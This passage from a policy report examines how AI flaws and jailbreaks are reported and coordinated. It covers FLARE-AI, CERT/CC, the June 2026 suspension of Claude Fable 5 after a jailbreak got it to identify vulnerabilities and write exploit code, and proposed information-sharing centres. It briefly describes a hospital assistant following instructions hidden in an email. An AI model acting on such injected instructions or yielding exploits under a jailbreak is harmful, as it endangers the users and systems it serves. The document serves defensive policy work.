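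| Collections of flaws and incidents | AI Vulnerability Database, AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, OECD |

Longpre and colleagues found that these systems asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, used different categories of harm and seldom exchanged machine-readable data. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they need to know a model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, yet most forms asked only for the model's name. Many AI researchers did not know about the forms at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. AISIRT had been inviting reports through CERT/CC's form since 2023, so part of the problem was that people had not heard of it.

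Between June and August 2025 the group consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and four for CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. Most of the organisations were North American or European. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the people who would receive the reports wanted detail.

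FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about a flaw: whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the user fills in a report for a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. For example, a pharmacist might notice that three companies' chatbots recommend the same dangerous dose. If she knows of no injury and sees no use for an attacker, she fills in a hazard report.

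She then names the three chatbots, picks a type of harm and describes what happened. The form shows up to 30 fields, depending on her answers, but only six are compulsory. She can choose "unknown" for a version number she does not have. The form has separate questions about how serious the flaw is for one person and for society. Academics requested this separation because a fault such as sycophancy can look minor in a single conversation but be severe across millions.

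FLARE-AI turns the pharmacist's answers into a file with labelled fields, which a recipient's software can sort or convert into its own format, such as CERT/CC's. It then suggests sending the file to the developers of the three chatbots she named, and to coordinators and databases selected by the type of flaw. She can change the selection, or download the file and send it herself. The site does not keep a copy by default.

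At launch, the FLARE-AI site was a demo. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of targets and a file to download. The connection with CERT/CC is the strongest recorded evidence of adoption. Greg Strom, an engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, did the technical work to link FLARE-AI to VINCE. Several AI companies advised on the design of the form, which is a smaller commitment than answering the reports submitted through it.

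Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. They present the tool as an aid to coordination, and it does not format reports for regulators.

### The case for an independent body

Bieringer and colleagues think that adapting existing security procedures will fail, and they want a trusted organisation that belongs to neither the vendors nor a government. Two of them, Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, also contributed to FLARE-AI, which connects existing institutions instead of replacing them, so the two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

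They instead see reports as a way for defenders to learn which attacks people actually use. Researchers already know the general ways to attack a model, and nearly every model is vulnerable to some of them. Existing collections help little with this, since five of the nine that Bieringer and colleagues examined rely on research papers and news stories, and only three on direct submissions.

Companies hold the missing information but have reasons to keep it secret, because a full account of an incident could expose a valuable model or private data. The independent body would help them share a flaw without exposing either. For example, if a certain string of text made a company's model repeat its confidential training data, the company could work out the underlying cause and demonstrate the same failure on a public model. The body would confirm that the demonstration was faithful and share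 it without naming the company, so that other developers could test their own models. This works only if somebody finds the true cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be impossible with some models.

They reject a government agency because of what happened in April 2025, when US funding for MITRE's work on the CVE database was about to run out. They also reject insurance companies, which would have an interest in the data. They propose regular audits to build trust but do not settle who would pay for them. CERT/CC would not currently meet their standard because, although it belongs to a university, CISA sponsors it, and a federal budget cut could take away its funding, as nearly happened to MITRE.

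An independent body is therefore desirable but expensive to create. It would also start without CERT/CC's contacts at hundreds of vendors, and vendors would have to trust it with secrets they do not share now. The verification service is worth building first because no existing institution offers it and CERT/CC's coordinators could use its results.

### Reports in bulk

Every plan for wider reporting makes reports easier to send but leaves someone else to read them. Bieringer and colleagues point out that an attack on a model can vary slightly with every query, whereas a software flaw is a single bug. Companies currently treat a serious vulnerability as a rare event and bring together engineers, lawyers and press officers to handle it, which they could not do several times a day.

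Sending one report to many recipients makes this worse. If 1,000 reports each go to 12 organisations and a first look takes ten minutes, the recipients spend 2,000 hours in total. A coordinator who looked at each report once would need about 167 hours and could then pass on only the valid ones. CERT/CC can do this for the reports it receives, but FLARE-AI's design also lets users send reports directly to every developer.

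Software can reduce the workload. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team to expect many reports that differ only slightly in wording, and suggested that the system look for similar meaning instead of exact matches. Cattell and Ghosh propose that software rerun the submitted examples before a person reads anything, and that isolated errors go to the vendor's ordinary feedback system. These measures suit large companies best, because a small developer may have no system that can take in structured files and would receive the same reports by email.

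### Who has to fix it

A report about a model can implicate several parties. In comments on NIST's draft framework for managing AI risk, Grant Deffenbaugh of the CERT division at the Software Engineering Institute asked whether the designer was at fault for not foreseeing a problem, the operator for training the system badly, or the user for giving it a task it was not made for. Bieringer and colleagues write that staff in many organisations already assume security is another team's job, and an uncertain cause gives them a further excuse.

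They suggest exact version numbers and an AI bill of materials, which lists the data, models and code used to build a system. Cattell and Ghosh are less hopeful because, although tools exist for listing a product's software components, they saw nothing equivalent for data sets, which also change over time. FLARE-AI has a field for a flaw's likely cause, but academics warned its designers that outsiders who find flaws usually cannot know whether the fault is in the training data or the system prompt.

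A coordinator doesn't have to decide who is to blame, because its job is only to tell everyone who might be able to act. Getting them to act is harder. The developer of the pharmacist's chatbot could retrain the model, and a company that had built it into a health app could add a filter, but each might wait for the other. Publishing what each company has done would put some pressure on both. CERT/CC's April notice could have applied that pressure if its records had distinguished a company that had changed its service from one that had never replied.

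### Circulating a working attack

A good report shows the recipient how to reproduce the flaw, so it may contain a working attack. For many software flaws, an attacker needs some skill to turn a description into an attack, but a jailbreak is often just text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. If it works on eight products, every extra recipient adds a chance of a leak, and a leak from one developer endangers the other seven.

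Leaving the attack out would also have a drawback, because a developer may then be unable to tell whether a flaw is a real danger or can be exploited only in a laboratory. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, argued that disclosures about machine learning should include working attacks more often, because many academic disclosures ignore practical obstacles such as getting access to the system.

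Part of the answer is to send different versions of a report to different recipients. Longpre and colleagues plan to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. FIRST's traffic light labels could show how widely each version may be shared. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so an intruder would not find a complete collection there, although each recipient would hold the reports it received. None of these measures prevents a user from downloading the report file and posting it on social media, where many jailbreaks already end up.

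It is less clear when an embargo should end. Alder's embargo ended when the patches were ready, but some weaknesses in models have no known repair, so waiting for a fix could mean never disclosing them. Bieringer and colleagues propose collecting harmful inputs over a period and releasing them in a batch, so that every developer can prepare its next model against all of them. But if the batches came out every three months, a company that had not received the original report might stay exposed for most of that time. For a flaw in several vendors' models, a better rule would be to send the attack to those vendors immediately, set a fixed date for a public summary, and leave the text of the attack out of the summary if it still works.

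### Should CERT/CC take safety flaws?

CERT/CC has already gone beyond a narrow idea of security by treating this jailbreak as a case for coordination, even though Google pays no rewards for jailbreaks and DeepSeek denied that this one was a vulnerability in its architecture. That decision seems right, because people with bad intentions can use a jailbreak, and finding vendors, warning them in confidence and choosing a disclosure date is the same work as with Alder's library.

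The argument for going further is that CERT/CC has the staff, the platform and the reputation, and that the three companies in the pharmacist's case need to be told just as much as eight makers of jailbroken chatbots. But CERT/CC's methods would suit her case poorly. Its experts know how to judge whether an attack works, but judging whether a dose is dangerous takes a doctor or pharmacologist. An embargo would also do harm, because with no attacker involved it would only keep patients from learning about a risk they could avoid today. Complaints about political bias would raise a different problem, since many people would distrust a ruling from a team that the Department of Homeland Security pays for.

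CERT/CC should therefore accept reports of flaws that an attacker could exploit in several vendors' models, including jailbreaks, and pass on other reports, though it is hard to find anyone to take them. The AI Incident Database would record the pharmacist's finding, but Cattell and Ghosh note that such databases neither coordinate disclosure nor give vendors a chance to reply. Until another body does this, she would have to contact the three companies herself and check later whether the chatbots still recommended the dose.

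## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

CERT/CC could warn chatbot makers about a jailbreak but could not make them act. In June 2026 the US government used export control law to force Anthropic to act. Three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a Commerce Department order led it to switch off both models for every customer. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak in this case was, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity.

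### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found a more limited jailbreak. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it.

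Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also claimed that Amodei refused and that the government then acted "reluctantly". In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true if officials made a clear demand without handing over the evidence for it.

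Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order was a restriction on particular users on the graded scale of deployment corrections, but it had the effect of a full shutdown.

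Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed suspended. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### An export without a shipment

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions he cited. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the second concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

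The main legal question is whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users send prompts and receive replies, but never see the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

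The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

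The process was also informal. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release, but in June neither side used any procedure from it for withdrawing a model after release. An analysis from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials targeted foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool immediately available, which would mean the government wanted a safety recall but had no law for one.

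### What changed before access returned

Anthropic added a new classifier and did not retrain the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the remaining answers lack the detail an attacker would need, but it did not publish the number of trials. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

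The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards Fable had before the order, though this does not establish how serious the Amazon finding was.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but his post gave other developers no technical standard to aim for.

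### Disagreement over severity

Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself presented Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a jailbreak that let people operate it had to be serious. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as finding the company's position "difficult to fathom". His conclusion depends on whether the jailbreak gave users the abilities that set Mythos apart. To establish that, the government needed to show that a jailbroken Fable could do something dangerous that other available models could not.

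Anthropic's evidence was a comparison of Fable with other models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. An outside cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings also saw only normal defensive work in them, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order.

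This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do, but it covers only those results. Someone who used the same technique on better-protected software might have got more from Fable than from a weaker model. To rule this out, Anthropic would have had to show that the technique failed on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published results are for Amazon's examples.

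Anthropic could also have searched its own records for other people using the technique, since it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days and the model had been on sale for three days. Its two public accounts of the suspension do not include the result of any such search.

The company has since proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Applying them to the events of June shows how much was missing.

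| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Public evidence on the Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Weaker models matched Amazon's results |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Anthropic called it narrow; Sacks's argument assumed otherwise |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Anthropic gave no success rate for the original safeguards |
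| Discoverability | People can easily find the technique | Amazon had it by 12 June; who else did is unknown |

With agreed scores, the two sides could have seen where they disagreed, probably on breadth, and what to test next. They would still have had to decide whether to withdraw the model, because the proposal sets no score at which a developer or government should do so. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a government would want to act well before that point.

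Independent testers could have run the broader comparison that was missing. They could have given jailbroken Fable and several weaker models the same set of, say, 50 hacking tasks, ranging from easy to very hard. Sacks's case would have been weak if Fable had solved no more tasks than the others, and Anthropic's would have been weak if Fable had solved ten that none of the others could. CAISI had the skills to run this test but belongs to the department that issued the order. The UK institute had already tested Fable and would have been more independent of both sides.

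A neutral coordinator like CERT/CC would have supplied a written report that both sides could read and a record of what the government asked and Anthropic answered. It would also have contacted OpenAI and the other developers whose models produced the same results. If those results were dangerous, suspending Fable alone left them available from other models. But coordination can take weeks, as it did with the eight chatbots, and the government believed it faced an urgent threat. A precautionary suspension of a few days, with a stated reason and a test for ending it, would have been easier to defend than an open-ended order.

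The published evidence favours Anthropic's case about severity, although most of it comes from Anthropic. But Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes official concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though it does not establish which group or how. That concern would help explain why the order covered Mythos as well as Fable. It would also mean that part of the dispute was about theft or unauthorised use, which a jailbreak score could not resolve.

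### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept working. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report, describes what the company told developers. Conversations already running on Fable ended with an error, and new ones went to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8. Software that called Fable directly stopped working until its developers switched it to another model.

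Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the US government on 23 June. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), the company had centred its product development on Fable and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". It employs Canadian developers in Canada, so it would have faced a problem even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable available to Americans.

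Legion's claim is hard to accept in full. Fable had been available for three days, and every competitor that used it lost it at the same time, though those using other companies' models lost nothing. Customers who had spent months building on a model would have a stronger complaint. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls might reduce the number of people affected by a future order, but developers would have to collect more personal data from everyone.

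The Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers could. Most had no comparable replacement, since Anthropic considered Mythos better at this than any other model. If the jailbreak was minor, the suspension weakened the partners' defences, although it was meant to protect them.

### An AI threat fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the GovAI institute and former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blamed the June dispute on the lack of routine contact between government and developers. She described their dealings as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up rules as they went. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), published on 15 July, proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where they could exchange classified information.

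She was thinking mainly of the next dispute, which she expects to concern biology. A developer might notice several accounts asking unusual questions about a pathogen but be unable to tell whether the questions resemble a foreign weapons programme. An intelligence analyst who could recognise the resemblance might never see the questions. At the centre, the developer could report the pattern, and the analyst could tell a security-cleared employee what to look for.

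Companies would share suspicious usage patterns, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about their models' abilities, and evidence of foreign targeting. They would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users. Agencies would share intelligence on who is seeking dangerous abilities and how. The centre's staff would assess these threats, test models in classified facilities and pass on warnings in a crisis.

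Hersman wants company and government representatives to govern the centre together. Its staff would include security-cleared experts on loan from developers, technical specialists from agencies such as the National Security Agency, and analysts from the CIA. Liaison officers could come from the Defense Department. Only US citizens could get clearance, so the centre would also produce less sensitive versions of its findings for other employees.

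| | ISAC | Proposed fusion centre |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Organisations in one sector | AI developers and government, including intelligence agencies |
| Main subject | Cyber threats and incidents | National security threats involving AI, starting with biology |
| Information | Mostly unclassified warnings and technical indicators | Classified intelligence and sensitive company findings |
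| Testing | Not a usual function | Classified evaluations of models |

The law currently discourages some of this sharing. A developer that passes on weapons-related findings may break export control rules, and competitors that pool information may face antitrust investigations. Hersman proposes legal protection for companies that share in good faith, and suggests that they combine anonymised data inside the centre instead of sending it to each other.

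### Secrecy, leverage and duplication

A classified centre would make disputes like the one in June even harder for customers and other outsiders to judge. An article from ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, said it was almost impossible to know from outside whether Anthropic or the government was right. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was already working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy can also slow a repair if some of the engineers who maintain a filter are foreigners who cannot read the full finding.

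Companies may also hesitate to share evidence with a government that can use it against them. CEPA, a think tank, pointed out that the June order hit a company that was already in litigation with the same administration. Hersman proposes a firewall that would bar officials from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. That would encourage companies to be frank, but officials would need some way to act if a developer revealed a truly dangerous jailbreak through the centre and refused to fix it. A workable rule might let officials use shared data to order an emergency suspension, with prompt review by a court, but not to impose fines.

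The firewall would not have stopped the June order, because Amazon took its finding directly to senior officials. Hersman also suggests offering companies protection from export controls as an incentive to join. This would give the government a different kind of leverage, since a developer that stayed out would still be exposed to the measure that shut down Fable.

The duplication objection is weaker. CAISI already tests models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares safety information among developers. The June executive order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes the resulting group of AI developers and essential services. The group deals with flaws in software such as hospital systems, not with foreign attempts to get weapons advice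 from a model. The planned AI-ISAC would be another channel for cyber threats.

Hersman's case is therefore strongest for a small centre that handles biological and other weapons threats, where secrecy is unavoidable and no equivalent channel exists. Settling a disagreement about a cyber jailbreak requires criteria that developers and customers can read, and testers whom both sides trust. Most of that work could stay unclassified, with only the working attack kept secret.

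## The United States plan for an AI information sharing centre

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, announced an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to set it up with help from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. The AI-ISAC would be a more ordinary body than the fusion centre for classified threats that Hersman proposed a year later. By mid-November 2026, the AI-ISAC had apparently still not opened.

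### What the plan asked for

The plan describes the centre in one sentence, as a way to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, meaning hospitals, banks, power companies and other essential services.

The plan does not define the term "AI-security threat", which could mean an attack on an AI system, like EchoLeak, or an attack that uses one, like the GTG-1002 campaign. Both kinds of attack worried the White House, which warned that attackers could corrupt AI training data and expected AI to become a better hacking tool. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that the centre could help agencies warn businesses about phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in models.

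The plan also recommends that DHS advise companies on how to repair and respond to weaknesses specific to AI, and that federal agencies tell companies about AI vulnerabilities they already know of. The White House wanted agencies to share these vulnerabilities through existing channels. Critics of the AI-ISAC would use existing channels for the centre's planned work as well.

### The 2025 playbook and the developers' own exchange

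CISA, which is part of DHS, had already tried to organise this kind of sharing through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. In June 2024 the JCDC held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented incident, and it later held a second. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says that participants examined how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, and what companies and governments would need to tell each other. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tested a draft playbook.

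CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 for AI developers, providers and adopters. In it, CISA asks a company to describe what happened, how staff noticed it, which parts of the AI system it affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what the company has done about it. CISA then checks the report, compares it with other intelligence and warns organisations that may be at risk.

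Suppose a hospital finds that its AI assistant has followed instructions hidden in a stranger's email. It could send CISA the email, the assistant's logs and the name of the model. CISA could then ask the developer and other hospitals whether they had seen anything similar. But this works only if the hospital notices the problem and, since sharing is voluntary, its lawyers let it report.

The largest developers also share information directly with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer can therefore hear about a jailbreak from a competitor, but a bank that has built that developer's model into its product depends on its supplier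 to pass on the warning.

### Progress since 2025

The fullest account of the AI-ISAC's progress comes from Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, who spoke at an industry summit on 3 February 2026. A draft memo with several options was circulating among the agencies, and he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Andersen wanted to strike the right balance between government and industry leadership without duplicating private groups. He hoped the design would be good enough that companies would not later create "a separate, parallel group".

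A private group, separate from the centre the White House asked for, had already taken the name AI-ISAC. Its press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (October 2025) announced a centre in Florida that offers to share AI threat information between government and industry.

The government moved faster on a different problem, coordinating the repair of security flaws. On 14 July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that engineers from industry and government use it to confirm flaws, decide which matter most and fix them without duplicating work. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle discloses flaws through CERT/CC's VINCE platform.

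If Claude found the fault in Alder's file server, Gold Eagle would be the right place to report it. Gold Eagle was not designed to take reports of a jailbreak of Claude itself, so it does not replace the AI-ISAC.

In October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders, and describes its job as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and others. CISA has no visible role, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

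The newest official statement comes from the task force's meeting on 12 November. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They also looked for ways for infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. Because these aims overlap heavily with the AI-ISAC's, the White House may give the centre's work to the task force, although the 2025 plan assigned it to the department that contains CISA.

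### A new centre or the existing ones

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, opposed the plan soon after its publication. The IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker may use. Nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or customised malware, and members need to see all their threats together to decide which to deal with first. The IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, and the National Council of ISACs connects it with other sectors. The government can use these bodies today to share any intelligence it has about AI threats.

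The United States had at least 28 ISACs by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. The IT-ISAC has an interest in whether another is created, since a new centre could take over some of its work. Even so, a new centre would need staff, money and secure systems, and its members would have to learn to trust each other.

Shaun Ee, one of the three researchers who proposed deployment corrections in 2023, welcomed the AI-ISAC in reactions collected by IAPS. He saw it as a chance to avoid the mistake of traditional software makers, who spent years putting features before security. This is a reason to start early, but it does not show that the work needs a separate institution.

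A better reason for an AI centre is that ISACs are organised by the victims' industries, while one model can be in use in all of them. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a law firm each see an AI assistant send a file to an unknown address. Each may report this to its own sector's centre as a minor oddity. A centre organised around models would be more likely to notice that the three assistants run on the same model, and would know whom to contact at the developer.

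The IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing works well for attacks that use AI, because the victim still sees a fake email or malware of a kind that existing centres understand. It is less convincing for faults in models, because a model's developer can add a filter against a jailbreak the same day, while phishing has no manufacturer who could repair it.

The cheapest way to get this benefit would be a group for AI developers within the IT-ISAC, with agreed ways to share information with the other centres. It could start under existing membership rules, and the government could build a separate body later if the group outgrew the IT-ISAC. The risk is that developers would not find the group useful and would build their own centre. Telecoms companies did something similar in May 2026, although a communications ISAC coordinated by CISA already existed. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish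 C2 ISAC Cyber Group* reports that eight of them founded a non-profit centre, with their own security chiefs as its board.

### Who would belong

The plan describes sharing information across critical infrastructure, which suggests that deployers such as hospitals would be members. But in February officials described a centre for the AI industry, which suggests a membership of developers.

| Possible member | What it could contribute | Main difficulty |
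|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Patterns of misuse across all its customers | It would reveal faults to competitors and customers |
| Deployer | Early signs of harm in daily use | It can seldom tell what caused them |
| Publisher of open models | Knowledge of how it trained the model | It cannot see how people use the copies |
| Foreign developer | Flaws that its models share with American ones | US agencies may refuse to share intelligence with it |

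Developers and deployers need each other's information. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic had the attackers' prompts and the victims had the traces of the intrusion. A centre for developers alone would not have combined this evidence or sent indicators of compromise to other possible targets.

A large membership makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a working jailbreak. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6 per cent with six members (1 − 0.99⁶) and more than 99 per cent with 500. The centre should therefore give the text of a jailbreak only to developers who can act on it, and send deployers a description of the danger and a way to reduce it.

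Publishers of open models are harder to include in the centre because they cannot monitor or recall copies of their models. Evidence of misuse would have to come from deployers. Publishers should still be members, because other developers may have built products on their models and would need to hear about corrections. Gold Eagle is a precedent, as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told Reuters that it includes developers of open-source models.

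Whether to admit foreign companies is partly a political question. CERT/CC's notice on the eight chatbots covered products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, so an American-only centre would miss developers with the same flaw. But under the 2025 plan, CAISI is also supposed to look for hidden weaknesses in AI systems from adversary countries, and the government seems unlikely to share intelligence with a company it is investigating. The centre could admit firms from allied countries and leave CERT/CC to warn everyone else, as it did DeepSeek.

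### What the 2015 Act protects

Before 2015, companies' lawyers often advised against sharing threat information because they feared lawsuits and attention from regulators (Baker McKenzie, *CISA liability protections terminate*). But Chinese state hackers had stolen secrets from Google and dozens of other companies, and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures showed that governments would hack private firms for political ends (CNAS, 2026). Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, which is easily confused with the agency also called CISA.

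The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections for companies that share this information:

- Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law, which limits cooperation between them.
- Companies have protection from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for cybersecurity purposes.
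- Outsiders cannot obtain what a company shared through freedom of information laws.
- The company keeps its trade secrets and its right to confidential legal advice.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes, with some exceptions in the statute.

In return, companies have to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. An analyst can do this easily for a list of internet addresses, but would have to go through a chatbot conversation line by line to decide which parts describe the attack.

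### Lapses, extensions and ANCHOR-CI

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has struggled to renew it since.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second, shorter lapse, Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it again in a stopgap funding bill, to 11 December 2026 |

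The law therefore did not lapse at the end of September 2026, but companies gained only ten more weeks. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that the February extension applied retroactively. This protected companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, though they could not have known in advance that it would.

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) attributes the deadlock largely to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants changes to address free speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support this. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating its own version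 because a vote to begin debate failed in July.

It is uncertain how much the lapses mattered. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the first seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. Some ISACs already protect members through their own agreements, which do not depend on Congress. Industry groups wrote in July 2026 that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, but they were lobbying for its renewal. People who have exchanged warnings for years can probably keep sharing them on trust for six weeks, but a new AI-ISAC would have no such history. Its members would include fierce competitors, whose lawyers would be deciding whether to join with only weeks left before the law expired.

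The Act protects specific threat information better than general discussion. Companies had relied on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a forum for general security discussions with officials, until DHS abolished it in March 2025. FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) criticised the lack of a replacement the following February.

The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived in the summer of 2026. Its four types of council advise DHS and bring officials together with infrastructure operators. Its initial term is two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). At the February summit, Andersen had said that the new forum could set up groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, so it could presumably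 create one on AI.

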